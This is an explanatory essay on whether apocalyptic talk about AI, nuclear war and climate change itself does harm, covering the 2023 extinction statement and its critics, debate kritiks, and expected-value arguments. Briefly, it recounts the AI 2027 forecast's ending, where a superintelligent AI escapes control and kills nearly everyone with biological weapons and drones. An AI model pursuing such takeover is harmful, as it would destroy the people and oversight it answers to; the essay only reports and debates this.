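# Is apocalyptic talk about AI and other risks itself a harm? The arguments from policy debate, critical theory and evidence

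## What is in dispute: the danger, or the way people talk about it

Scientists, company heads and politicians have warned repeatedly that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. Some critics doubt the danger, while others object to the warnings themselves, arguing that they spread fear, strengthen the wrong people or overlook those whom AI already hurts. These critics say the warnings would do such harm even if the danger were real. Similar disputes arose over nuclear war and climate change. The dispute over AI began in earnest in the spring of 2023, much of it prompted by a single sentence.

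The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published the sentence on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic). The sentence contains no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would happen. The organisers explained in a preamble that people found it "difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks", and that such a short text might open up discussion. The German broadcaster DW quoted the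 preamble in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

Much of the discussion was hostile. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*, Sasha Luccioni, a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, called the risk "very hypothetical", whereas pandemics were hurting millions of people at that moment. Luccioni also accused the companies of steering the public away from asking whether their systems were legal. The linguist Emily Bender saw a "media stunt" that made the technology look more powerful than it was and drew attention away from surveillance, bias and exploited labour. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist, asked, "Is extinction status that necessary for something to be important?"

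Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, conceded that recent advances had perhaps raised the chance that some future system would go rogue and kill everyone, but they refused to call this a global priority. They argued that a malicious or reckless person with AI's help was more likely to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and could do it sooner. In their view, the worst dangers of past technologies came from people who used them to gather wealth and power. The company heads who had signed the statement on extinction risk were well placed to do the same, and the rules they were proposing would entrench them. Focusing on rogue machines might therefore worsen the likelier harms.

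Lazar and colleagues also argued that any signatory who thinks present systems or their immediate successors might kill us all should shut down the data centres, while any who think the danger is further off should first attend to what is urgent. They assumed most signatories held the milder view. That assumption no longer fits at least some of the people who warn of the danger. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that in September 2026 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

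### Three claims that people run together

These critics were making three different claims, often in the same breath.

A critic may argue that the danger is not real, or is much smaller than claimed. This is a claim about machines and our ability to control them, so only evidence about those things can settle it. Luccioni's description of the danger as "very hypothetical" is an example.

A critic may agree that the danger is real and still hold that the warning has bad effects. Judging that claim requires evidence from psychology, history and politics about whether frightened people act or give up, how governments use emergencies, and where money and attention go. Bender's complaint about attention, known as the distraction argument, is a claim of this kind, as is Lazar and colleagues' worry about entrenched companies.

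A critic may instead object that the warning wrongs people by what it says or leaves out, regardless of its consequences. Raji's question suggests this objection. If a harm must threaten the whole species to count as a global priority, a person arrested because of a faulty face match can infer that the arrest counts for less. No experiment could refute this objection, because it concerns what speakers owe to the people they speak for. Lazar and colleagues also touched on it when they called for more power for groups missing from the list of signatories, many of which had described AI's dangers to society for years but received less attention.

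Whether apocalyptic talk is itself a harm depends on its effects and on whether it wrongs anyone. This is a separate question from whether AI will kill us. Critics can't show that the danger is imaginary by pointing to a warning's bad consequences, and defenders who prove the danger real still haven't shown that the warning did any good. Competitive debaters use this distinction in a type of argument called the kritik, in which one team attacks the other's assumptions or language and can leave its predictions unchallenged.

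Outside debate, people usually make the three claims together, which weakens them. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an early 2024 Scientific American essay by Bender and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), argued that AI's power to wipe out humanity was imagined and that companies used it to misdirect regulators. It also argued that the harms deserving study included the disempowerment of the poor and heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families. Hanna and Bender supported the first point by comparing language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" with no ability to reason. That description has not held up. Even Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who are skeptical of superintelligence forecasts, report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that progress has been rapid on tasks whose answers can be checked, and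 they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But Hanna and Bender's points about regulators and the other harms don't depend on that description, so its failure is not a reason to reject the whole essay.

The psychologist and AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus combined two of the claims more carefully. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, had told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might be gone within five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) answered that nobody had convincingly explained how a superintelligent machine, even one with a motive, would kill every human being. He separately charged that a decade of such warnings had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time. Investors might have put in the same money without the warnings,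 so the charge needs more evidence than the coincidence of warnings and funding. But it could be true even if Marcus were wrong about extinction.

Nobody can weigh a warning's effects without some view of the danger. If the AI critic Meredith Whittaker was right to call extinction by AI a "ghost story", the lost sleep and misdirected grants do only harm. If the danger is substantial, the same harms may be what it takes to avoid something far worse, and it becomes more useful to ask whether a differently worded warning would give the same protection with less harm. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, draws roughly this conclusion from Whittaker's remark, writing that if it is true, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere, and if it is false, attempts to silence talk of the danger are misguided. Häggström, a mathematician who sympathises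 with the people who warn, complains that critics seldom say why the danger is unreal. Marcus is one who does. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that if AI is about to improve itself into superintelligence and rapidly transform the world, that may be the most important truth in human history.

The complaint that a warning wrongs people depends less on whether the danger is real, but it still depends on it. Speaking for "humanity" while saying little about the people AI is already hurting looks callous if the catastrophe is a fantasy, but more like triage if it is likely. The complaint also depends on whether the speaker is sincere. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the 2023 statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. That is an accusation of deceit,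 so it fails against anyone who believes what they are saying, and Marcus accepts that many people inside the companies do. Sincerity doesn't make a warning's effects harmless, though, because a sincere warning can frighten people just as badly.

### A number, a story and an alarm

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Such damage includes cases where people survive but permanently lose control of their fate. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's population would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered. The term describes a kind of outcome, without implying how likely it is or when it might happen.

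Apocalyptic framing is a way of speaking that presents a danger as one that could end humanity or civilisation, usually soon and unless people act now. People can frame a danger this way even when it threatens nothing of the kind, and they can discuss existential risk in a calm tone. Some critics object to the term itself. Hanna and Bender, for example, list "existential risk" among the industry's "fearmongering terminology". That goes too far, because people who think extinction is unlikely also need a term for that risk.

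Warnings about AI come in at least three forms. The calmest is a probability estimate. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026); a minority of much higher answers pulled the mean up. Calmly stated estimates can still differ greatly. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question before the talks began, the mean was 50.5%, though these people had chosen to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the researchers' question to 241 AI models, observes that human judgments "diverge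 widely".

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, has an ending in which a superintelligent AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it finds the remaining people in its way, so it infects almost all of them with quiet-spreading biological weapons, triggers the infection with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. The psychologist Steven Pinker opens a long attack on AI doom with this passage (Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*). Each added detail can only lower the probability that events will go exactly that way, yet it makes the ending easier to picture. Sceptics consider this a trick. A forecaster might reply that readers can't check a bare percentage, whereas someone who writes a scenario has at least committed to a mechanism.

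The third form is a call to emergency action. On 2 December 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and threatened the "very future existence of the human race" (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). He wants Congress to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and to pause work on other advanced systems. He conceded that some people would call this alarmist and that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, but said "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026).

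An objection to one of these forms may not apply to another. Someone who worries about emergency powers has reason to object to Sanders but hardly any to object to a survey, while worry about despair is more of a reason to look at the drones. But people mix the forms. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has also put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee who defended Coxon in September 2026, wrote in a single post that "AI could kill all humans!" and that the chance was above 10% within a decade. Millions of people saw the post, and it is hard to tell whether they took it as an estimate or an alarm.

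The 2023 statement combines a warning of extinction from AI with a single demand, that the world treat the risk as a priority. It gives no probability and describes no scenario. Others have since used it to support larger demands. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it in arguing that avoiding extinction requires every relevant company and government to join in halting the race to superintelligence.

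### Who is arguing

Most of the argument comes from four camps. People who warn of AI extinction, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect an AI smarter than humans to pursue its own goals at our expense, and they want governments to halt or strictly limit its development. Accelerationists, for whom the investor Marc Andreessen wrote a manifesto in 2023, want developers to build AI faster and see fear and regulation as the real enemy. Critical scholars of AI, including DAIR, focus on surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias, and insist that communities may refuse a harmful system altogether. A fourth group considers AI transformative but rejects framing it as an extinction threat. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object that both utopians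 and dystopians treat it as something like a separate species.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one founding text from each of the first three camps and concluded that all three make AI's course look fixed in advance, which narrows the policies that anyone considers. Because they read only one document per camp, their conclusion applies to those texts more than to the movements behind them. It also fits the three texts unevenly. They attribute a kind of fatalism to critical scholarship, yet they also find that DAIR's text treats AI as something people can reshape or reject. Kapoor and colleagues instead put many AI company heads in the same quadrant as some of the industry's strongest critics because, in their view, both expect superintelligence to sweep institutions aside.

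The company heads fit none of the camps well. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a warning of extinction from AI while building AI themselves, which caused much of the anger at the statement. The science writer Philip Ball calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry has imposed (Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*). Lennard (2026) makes a version of the distraction argument in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, saying that the choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages the public to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

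Much of the vocabulary used to discuss AI risk comes from earlier debates about nuclear war and climate change. The nuclear debate supplied the idea that people might end their own history with something they had made, along with "arms race", "non-proliferation" and the Doomsday Clock. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, used the nuclear comparison in 2023 when he called for the conversations that nuclear scientists had held before the atomic bomb. Pinker used it for the opposite purpose, taking the title of his essay from a comic song of 1959 about everyone dying together in a nuclear war. Climate politics supplied "tipping point", "denial", the declared "emergency" and the quarrel over "doomism", meaning talk so bleak that it persuades people nothing can help. An older argument about alarm came with this vocabulary, but it fits AI only loosely. In 1959 nobody doubted that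 hydrogen bombs existed and worked, so a critic of nuclear alarm had to argue mainly about what the alarm did to people and whom it left out, whereas a critic of AI alarm can still dispute whether the danger is real.

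## How debaters build the case against apocalyptic rhetoric

Since at least the mid-1990s, American school and university students have argued in policy debate that talk of catastrophe itself does harm. In these contests, one team defends a government policy before a judge and the other opposes it. Because their opponents respond, debaters have had to separate steps that essayists tend to run together, and they have worked out most of the replies to the argument. They also exaggerate, in large part because of how judges score rounds.

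In policy debate, two teams of two argue over a resolution that an organising body sets for the year, usually about what the US federal government should do. The affirmative team proposes a plan that falls under the resolution, and the negative team gives the judge reasons to reject it. Each debater makes a constructive speech, answers three minutes of questions about it and later gives a rebuttal, and the round takes about an hour and a half, according to DebateUS's *The Basic Structure of Policy Debate*. According to the National Speech & Debate Association's *Debate 101*, beginners can expect four to eight rounds at a tournament and will switch sides during it. The same student may warn of nuclear war in one round and ridicule the idea in another.

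Debaters present most of their evidence as cards. A card is a passage from a published source that a debater reads aloud under a one-line summary, called a tag, which the debater writes. Many debaters speak extremely fast. A former competitor, writing in the CTBTO Youth Group's *CYG Newsletter, June 2021* (2021), remembered teenagers at 7:45 in the morning invoking the doomsday clock at 350 words a minute. At that speed, a judge may catch the tag but miss most of the passage.

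### Why so many cases end in extinction

The Cross Examination Debate Association (CEDA), an American college debate organisation, teaches beginners that every argument needs an impact, the final harm or benefit that follows. In a sample case from CEDA's *Impacts*, the debater argues that the climate is changing, that cutting US alliances would lower emissions, and that climate change causes extinction. Extinction is the impact, and without it the judge has no reason to care about the other two claims.

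When both teams have an impact, the judge must compare them by size, likelihood or how soon each would happen. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear terrorist attack that would certainly end humanity. The plan is also certain to spread nuclear weapons to more countries, which has a 1% chance of ending humanity. A judge who puts size first votes for the plan, and a judge who puts likelihood first votes against it. Yet if the attack would otherwise go ahead, the plan lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point and raises it by the same amount. The result depends on which factor the judge puts first, so debaters prepare for the judge who puts size first.

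Because no disaster is bigger than extinction, a team whose argument ended in a smaller one could lose on size alone. CEDA describes the "race" that followed once teams noticed this. The collapse of the Mexican state, for example, could not outweigh a war between the United States and China that killed everyone, unless the collapse did too. According to CEDA, debaters now regrettably neglect some serious problems simply because they don't end in extinction.

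The chains of cause and effect can get far-fetched. A judge at Ethos Debate, a debate-coaching website, watched a team argue that helping China with its jellyfish would end in nuclear war. Another post on the site, *Revisiting Nuclear War Part 1*, suggests that a chain is generally too long if a team needs three or four sources to get from the plan to the disaster. Arithmetic supports this, since four steps that each have an even chance leave about a 6% chance of reaching the end.

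Students who argue this way bring up extinction because leaving it out loses rounds, not necessarily because they fear it. Debate is therefore a poor guide to why scientists warn about AI, but it is useful for learning what an argument against such warnings needs to work.

### Attacking the words instead of the prediction

A negative team that faces an extinction claim can deny it or answer with a kritik (the German spelling of "critique"). Bennett, in *An Introduction to the "Kritik"*, dates its arrival in policy debate to 1991 and traces it to philosophers such as Heidegger and Foucault, while Smith (2021), in *The Kritik-Focus Model of Debate*, puts it in the 1980s. One of Bennett's examples, a 1996 kritik of apocalyptic talk, is that debaters bring up nuclear war so often that they dull people's horror of it and so make it more likely. The former competitor who remembered the early-morning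 speeches did report going numb to the reality of nuclear war, but that is one person's recollection, and it isn't evidence that numbness makes war more likely.

Kritiks exploit the fact that a judge's vote doesn't put any plan into effect. Judges normally imagine that the government will adopt the plan, a convention that debaters call fiat, and then weigh the results. Kritik teams ask the judge to weigh the words spoken in the round instead, because those are real.

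A typical kritik has a link, an impact and an alternative. The link is something the other team said or assumed, the impact is the harm that results, and the alternative is a better way to think or act. In a short example from CEDA, the link is that the affirmative describes China as a driver of conflict, and the impact is that treating China as a threat provokes the war everyone fears. The alternative is for policymakers to rethink how they understand Chinese actions, which the negative can argue for without having to show that China is harmless.

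CEDA's *Apocalyptic Rhetoric K* (2024) gives novices a ready-made kritik and the affirmative's answers to it. Its examples concern global warming because the season's topic was climate and energy. In *The best 2425 Climate/Energy res*, Revelins had asked other members of CEDA's forum which wording of that topic would suit beginners.

Suppose an affirmative team wants the government to build power lines and says that warming will otherwise end civilisation. The negative team opens with two cards, one about the people such talk silences and one about how it makes disaster more likely. It can then add links that fit the affirmative's wording. If the affirmative spoke of an emergency, the negative can use a card on how emergencies move power from legislatures to executives. If the affirmative called climate a security problem, the negative can use one on the risk of military involvement and confrontation.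 Another link is "climatism", the geographer Mike Hulme's name for letting climate override every other value.

The negative can argue that apocalyptic rhetoric does several kinds of harm. It can claim that alarm breeds scepticism and despair, which would worsen the problem the affirmative wants to solve; debaters call this "turning the case". It can also claim that the rhetoric leads to militarisation, or to "climate necropolitics", the geographer Meredith DeBoom's term for sacrificing some people's lives and land in the name of saving the planet. As an alternative, the negative can propose "farsightedness", in which citizens publicly compare rival accounts of the future, or simply ask the judge to reject the affirmative's case along with its apocalyptic story.

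The two sides then dispute the framework, meaning what the judge should weigh. The negative wants the judge to act as someone responsible for scholarship and to ask whether the affirmative's description of the world deserves support. The affirmative wants the judge to ask whether the world would be better with the plan. Under the negative's framework, the affirmative can be right about every fact and still lose. The kritik matters under the affirmative's framework only to the extent that the affirmative's words have consequences.

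### What the cards support

The compilers left long passages under their tags, so anyone can check one against the other. The match is often poor.

The opening tag in CEDA's file calls the affirmative's apocalypticism a tool of white supremacy that silences marginalised people. The passage beneath it is by Astrida Neimanis, Cecilia Åsberg and Johan Hedrén, who work in the environmental humanities. They grant that apocalyptic stories may raise awareness, and ask writers to balance them "with alternative narratives" that encourage people to take part. They relate doomsday scenarios to older doctrines that allowed colonised and poor people no future, and they think that talk of a crisis can erase the agency of the groups it places on the brink of extinction. This gives some support to the tag's claim about silencing. But they don't accuse anyone of using climate warnings as a tool of white supremacy,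 and they don't ask people to stop issuing them.

The other opening card is offered as evidence that apocalyptic framing makes extinction more likely. It is a Guardian essay by Dorian Lynskey on why films, novels and pop songs are so full of the end of the world. Lynskey considers the mood ancient, self-flattering and, lately, constant, and remarks that social media make things worse than they need to be. That remark is the closest the passage comes to supporting the claim, and Lynskey closes by saying that the world holds too many nasty surprises "for us to be complacent". The compilers also tell the judge to reject the affirmative's "apocalyptic soap opera", a phrase taken from a foolish husband complaining about the news in the television series *The White Lotus*.

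DeBoom's research is a stronger basis for worry, but not quite for worry about apocalyptic rhetoric. It concerns Chinese state companies that mine uranium in Namibia and the minority communities there who bear the damage. DeBoom argues that climate mitigation should include reducing such violence, and says explicitly that this is not a call to abandon efforts against climate change. Officials justified the mining with "Ecological Civilization", a Chinese vision of a green future. If people can use a hopeful slogan to justify sacrifice as well as a frightening one, the harm may come from grand goals in general, and toning down apocalyptic rhetoric would not remove it.

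Some tags rely on a word's double meaning, and others have no support in the source. One tag is that fear "causes repression", but in the passage Brian Martin and Patrick Hodder report that fear can make people repress a problem that overwhelms them, which is psychological rather than political repression. Elsewhere the compilers accuse climatism of "psychic violence", citing Jennifer Bernstein's review of a book by Hulme, which never mentions such violence. Bernstein admires the book but finds its account of climatism's bad consequences "thin" and its picture of climatists "a bit of a straw man".

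Other cards represent their sources more accurately. Johannes Kester and Benjamin Sovacool warn that comparing climate policy to the Second World War could militarise it, and Martin and Hodder argue that an emergency frame can crowd out democratic decisions. But the compilers state these possible effects as fact in their tags.

Debaters were simplifying their sources in this way long before the climate file. In *Is It More Important to Protect Rights or Avert War?*, Cheshier complained that closing speeches "convert nuance into absolutism" and criticised how debaters used two favourite books. For almost twenty years, students had quoted Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* to argue that any risk of nuclear war outweighs everything else, though Schell denied that preventing extinction could justify crimes. Their opponents quoted Daniel Callahan's *The Tyranny of Survival* to argue that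 appeals to survival destroy all other values, though Callahan wanted people to separate real threats from imaginary ones and balance survival against other values.

A bad tag doesn't refute the source it summarizes. Neimanis and her co-authors may be right that warnings need other stories alongside them, and later evidence could confirm the claim about despair. But the scholars quoted in the file mostly support the modest conclusion that people should warn with more care, which is hard to win a debate with.

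### Fighting extinction with extinction

The negative tells the judge to stop thinking apocalyptically, arguing that such thinking brings the apocalypse closer. This looks like a contradiction, but the scoring helps explain it. CEDA points out that a team whose impact is inequality can lose to a team with a larger impact, but not if it says that inequality causes extinction. Teams that criticize extinction claims therefore have the same incentive to make them as every other team.

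The compilers also use apocalyptic language themselves, applying it to other harms. To show that everyday injustice matters as much as war, they quote the psychiatrist Bandy Lee (the file misspells the name), who cites an estimate that relative poverty kills as many people every fifteen years as a nuclear war that left 232 million dead. That is about 15 million deaths a year, which the passage describes as "an ongoing, unending, in fact accelerating thermonuclear war". Another card likens dehumanisation to a "Fifth Horseman of the Apocalypse". The "reject" card seems to be the work of the geographer Erik Swyngedouw, although the compilers credit other scholars. Its message is that the catastrophe has already happened to much of the world.

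A critic can fairly argue that an opponent who cares above all about preventing extinction should stop using apocalyptic rhetoric because it makes extinction more likely. The critic doesn't have to share the opponent's priorities to make this internal critique. But the critique is a prediction, so it needs evidence that alarm raises the risk, and the Lynskey essay provides none. The cards on scepticism and despair at least provide a possible mechanism, since discouraged people may do less about warming.

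The argument does contradict itself once the negative also wins its preferred framework, under which the judge weighs language before results. The negative's own language then counts too, including its warning that the judge must vote its way or face extinction. An affirmative team can turn that into a kritik of the kritik, a tactic Bennett recommends. To stay consistent, the negative must either condemn apocalyptic appeals as wrong in themselves and give up the extinction impact, or keep the impact and argue about consequences.

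### The affirmative's answers

The affirmative can start by denying that descriptions create dangers. The file's card is from Thierry Balzacq, a scholar of international relations who observes that nothing anyone says about a typhoon changes what a typhoon is. This refutes only the most extreme version of the kritik, which hardly anyone outside a debate round believes. The ordinary version is unaffected, because Balzacq accepts that language shapes how people perceive a threat, and perceptions affect what governments do about it. The compilers' tag, "Reps don't shape reality" ("reps" being representations), leaves out that concession.

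An affirmative team can also defend scenario planning, which means imagining several possible futures and asking how a policy would fare in each. Militaries and companies use it to prepare for events they can't forecast. The team can argue that disasters are hard to prevent without imagining them first, and that its story about the end of civilisation is meant to help people prepare rather than to frighten them.

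Neither side's card is about scenario planning, however. The affirmative quotes the political theorist Samuel Bagg, who wants theorists to draw on many disciplines to predict the effects of large changes, such as opening borders or abolishing prisons. He makes a good case for thinking ahead, arguing that such predictions guard against reckless experiments like the ones that led to Mao's famine. The negative replies with a *Harvard Business Review* article in which Roger Martin mocks companies for mistaking long budgets and spreadsheets for strategy. In its tag for the card, the negative adds that "unpredictability is key", but Martin criticises managers who use unpredictability as an excuse for not making choices.

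The question remains open in the file, and the better objection to debaters' scenarios is missing from both cards. Debaters build a single path to extinction and win by making it sound likely, while planners consider several futures and try not to become attached to any of them. This is a reason to do scenario planning properly. It doesn't give the negative a reason to oppose the practice, since the negative also predicts, in its own kritik, what alarming language will lead to.

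The affirmative also has cards to say that fear motivates people and that extinction outranks other harms. Robin Veldman found apocalyptic belief and environmental activism together among some committed activists, but doesn't claim that one inevitably causes the other. Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett argue that because extinction would mean the loss of all future generations, even tiny reductions in the risk are worth a great deal. The compilers use a card by Richard Epstein and Y. Zhao to defend framing threats as extinction, but Epstein and Zhao ask in it for a "non-sensationalist message" on the subject, so the affirmative's tags are no more reliable than the negative's.

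The affirmative team's most useful reply is the permutation, which is to argue that the judge can accept both the plan and the kritik's alternative. For example, we could build the power lines and also talk about the climate more thoughtfully. In support, the file cites an experiment by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. They found that dire messages about warming increased scepticism, but concluded that adding a possible solution avoids the problem. An affirmative team can always offer its plan as that solution.

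Whether the permutation succeeds depends on which alternative the negative has chosen. Farsightedness combines easily with almost any plan. Its source, the sociologist Fuyuki Kurasawa, wants citizens to judge which dark stories about the future are plausible so that they can avert cataclysms, and would presumably welcome a well-argued warning. Rejection can't be combined with the plan, because it means voting the plan down. But then the negative has to explain why poor wording is a reason to reject a good policy. If the affirmative offers to drop the offending words, the negative can answer that it is too late to take them back, but that answer makes sense only if the judge's job is to evaluate the debaters' language.

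### Should judges listen to kritiks at all?

In *Post-Modern Critiques as Stratagems in the Policy Debate Discourse*, Glass called the kritik perhaps the most dramatic change in policy debate in a decade. By 2009, a coach writing in the University of Georgia's *Contemporary Critical Debate* was describing its "move from marginality to ubiquity". In 2013, a team from Emporia State University became the first to win both of American college debate's national championships in one season. It won both finals with kritiks on the affirmative side, where teams normally propose a plan. Debaters call the resulting quarrel over what debate is for the "clash of civilizations", and Smith reports that it often divides them by race.

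Bennett collects dozens of practical complaints from opponents of the kritik. They say the affirmative must prepare to defend every assumption behind its topic, while the negative can reuse one kritik for a whole career. Any assumption rests on another, so a team can keep asking "why?" until time runs out. And a kritik without an alternative gives the judge nothing to compare the plan with. Slow Boring's *How critical theory is radicalizing high school debate* gives the example of a team that answers a proposal to raise the minimum wage with revolutionary Marxism and dismisses the proposal as irrelevant.

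The complaint that matters most to the dispute over apocalyptic talk is that the harm isn't unique. If newspapers, films and politicians already speak of the end of the world, one more speech changes next to nothing, and neither does voting against it. In *Kritiking as Argumentative Praxis*, Zompetti and Lain (2005) call the demand for a unique harm a "cult of uniqueness" that leaves anyone who wants to overhaul a whole system with nothing to say. They suggest that a judge can vote for a process of rethinking, much as they would for a plan. Their example is a negative team that used the literary critic Edward Said's work to question how Americans construct knowledge about the Middle East.

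The suggestion justifies the kritik as an exercise, and it may well be a good one for students, but it is less convincing as an argument about harm. A habit such as littering can be bad even though each instance does little damage, but the critic still has to show that the habit does damage, and a vote to "rethink" doesn't show that.

Smith's interviews with coaches and former debaters show what each side fears losing. Tiffany Dillard-Knox, who directs debate at the University of Louisville, recalls that before kritiks "literally anything went", and that people who only wanted to win would use arguments without thinking of the people they were debating. William Repko, who directs debate at Michigan State University, agrees that some disputes in critical theory make for excellent rounds, but wants everyone to agree on a topic first. Srinidhi Mupalla, who debated in both styles, has forgotten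 the details of missile defence but still remembers the perspectives. The labour organiser Robel Worku warns that activists who ignore policy details let the powerful set the terms. Smith favours kritiks and used only six of the twelve interviews, so these are informed opinions more than a measure of how kritiks affect students.

### A round about AI

In 2025, students in Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one format that focuses on values, argued over the resolution that developing artificial general intelligence is immoral. Policy debaters may take up AI next. The National Federation of State High School Associations listed five candidate resolutions for the 2027–28 season in *Five Resolutions Advance to Final Ballot for 2027-28 National Policy Debate Topic* (2026). One would have the United States step up negotiations with China towards an agreement on AI governance, climate change, global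 health security or outer space. Another concerns binding nuclear arms control. The federation will announce the winner in early January 2027.

Imagine that the China resolution wins. The round that follows is invented.

The affirmative proposes a treaty under which China and the United States inspect each other's largest data centres, and neither trains a more powerful AI until both are satisfied that people can control the previous one. The first speaker calls this "humanity's last chance" and says that without the treaty, the AI race will produce a machine that escapes control and kills everyone.

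The negative team doesn't dispute any of this. Its first speaker objects to the phrase "last chance" and argues that such talk gives security officials control of AI, and that they will decide its future in secret, excluding the workers it displaces and the people police use it to track. The speaker asks the judge to reject last-chance language and endorse a public debate about what AI is for.

This helps the affirmative, because judges generally accept a claim that the other team hasn't disputed, so the judge must now assume that the race ends in extinction. The second affirmative speaker points this out and adds that describing a machine differently doesn't change its intentions. The speaker then offers a permutation: negotiate the treaty, include unions and civil-rights groups in the delegation, and drop the phrase. The negative replies that a team can't take back a speech, and that the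 affirmative has adopted the alternative while still treating the issue as an emergency.

A judge who weighs results will easily vote affirmative, because the harm from one phrase, even if real, is small beside a catastrophe that both teams accept. A judge who weighs language could vote negative, but would first want to know how people should speak without alarm about a danger that the negative agrees will kill them.

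The negative could have done better by linking the alarm to the treaty. It might have argued that frightened negotiators would accept inspections too weak to catch cheating, or that officials would use the emergency to keep the most powerful systems for themselves. It might also have questioned how likely extinction was. Even the judge who cares only about results would have had to weigh those arguments. The permutation would not have answered them, because adding a union leader to the delegation doesn't make inspections better at catching cheating.

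## The case for naming extinction: stakes, foresight and candour

A debater who names extinction can win on the size of the harm alone. People who warn of extinction outside debate also appeal to its size, but they make two other arguments that don't depend on it. They argue that people must imagine a catastrophe before they can avert it, and that anyone who believes the danger is real owes it to others to say so. A critic who refutes one of these three arguments still has to answer the other two. The arguments also conflict in places, so a speaker can't always rely on all three.

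### Five hundred trillion lives

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan compared a nuclear war that killed several hundred million people with one that also filled the sky with smoke, caused a "nuclear winter" and killed everyone. The second war would kill about four billion more of the people then alive. Sagan thought the true difference was far larger, because extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. He estimated that they would number 500 trillion people, assuming that humanity would otherwise last ten million more years, which he thought typical of a successful species.

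Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Global Catastrophes*, work out what this number implies. Like most risk analysts, they multiply the size of a loss by its probability, so cutting the chance of extinction by one in 500 trillion is worth one life, and cutting it by one in 500 million is worth a million lives. They also report a monetary estimate by the judge Richard Posner that doesn't assume a ten-million-year future. Posner valued each life at only $50,000 and counted 12 billion lives, twice the world's population in 2004, for a total loss of $600 trillion. Even on those figures, cutting the risk by one in 500 million is worth more than $1 million. Baum and Barrett infer that society should invest heavily in preventing such catastrophes, "at the expense of virtually all other objectives".

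The journalist Jonathan Schell had made a similar argument without the calculations. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), he asked readers to picture a war that left a few million survivors, who might one day repopulate the planet. He then asked them to picture a substance that sterilised everyone but did no other harm, so that the species would end without anyone dying early. Schell called this loss a "second death", separate from the deaths of individuals. He considered the stake infinite, in human terms, and wrote that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that we have no right to gamble with extinction and must treat the mere possibility of it as though it were certain.

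Schell's treatment of extinction as an infinite loss leaves no way to compare extinction risks. If every fraction of an infinite loss is infinite, then a one-in-two chance of extinction is no worse than a one-in-a-trillion chance. A government choosing between two treaties would have no reason to prefer the one that removes more of the danger. Sagan's number is a guess, but it is finite, so it allows these comparisons.

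Multiplying stakes by probability still gives strange results when the probabilities are tiny. Suppose a stranger offers to save 500 trillion lives in exchange for your wallet. If you think there is even a one-in-500-trillion chance that the offer is genuine, it is worth at least one life on average by this method, so you should hand over the wallet. Philosophers call this willingness to let remote chances of enormous payoffs outweigh everything else "fanaticism", and many take it as a sign that simple multiplication fails at the extremes. The objection has less force against warnings about AI, because the median estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers isn't a remote chance. However, nobody can measure how much a single speech or open letter changes that figure, and the effect may be tiny.

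Critics also object to long chains of causes, as debaters do. If a catastrophe requires six steps, each with a 50% chance, its probability is only 1.6%. The 3NR's *some notes on impacts* (2011) advises debaters to attack a chain as early as possible, since refuting one link removes the argument for every disaster that follows from it.

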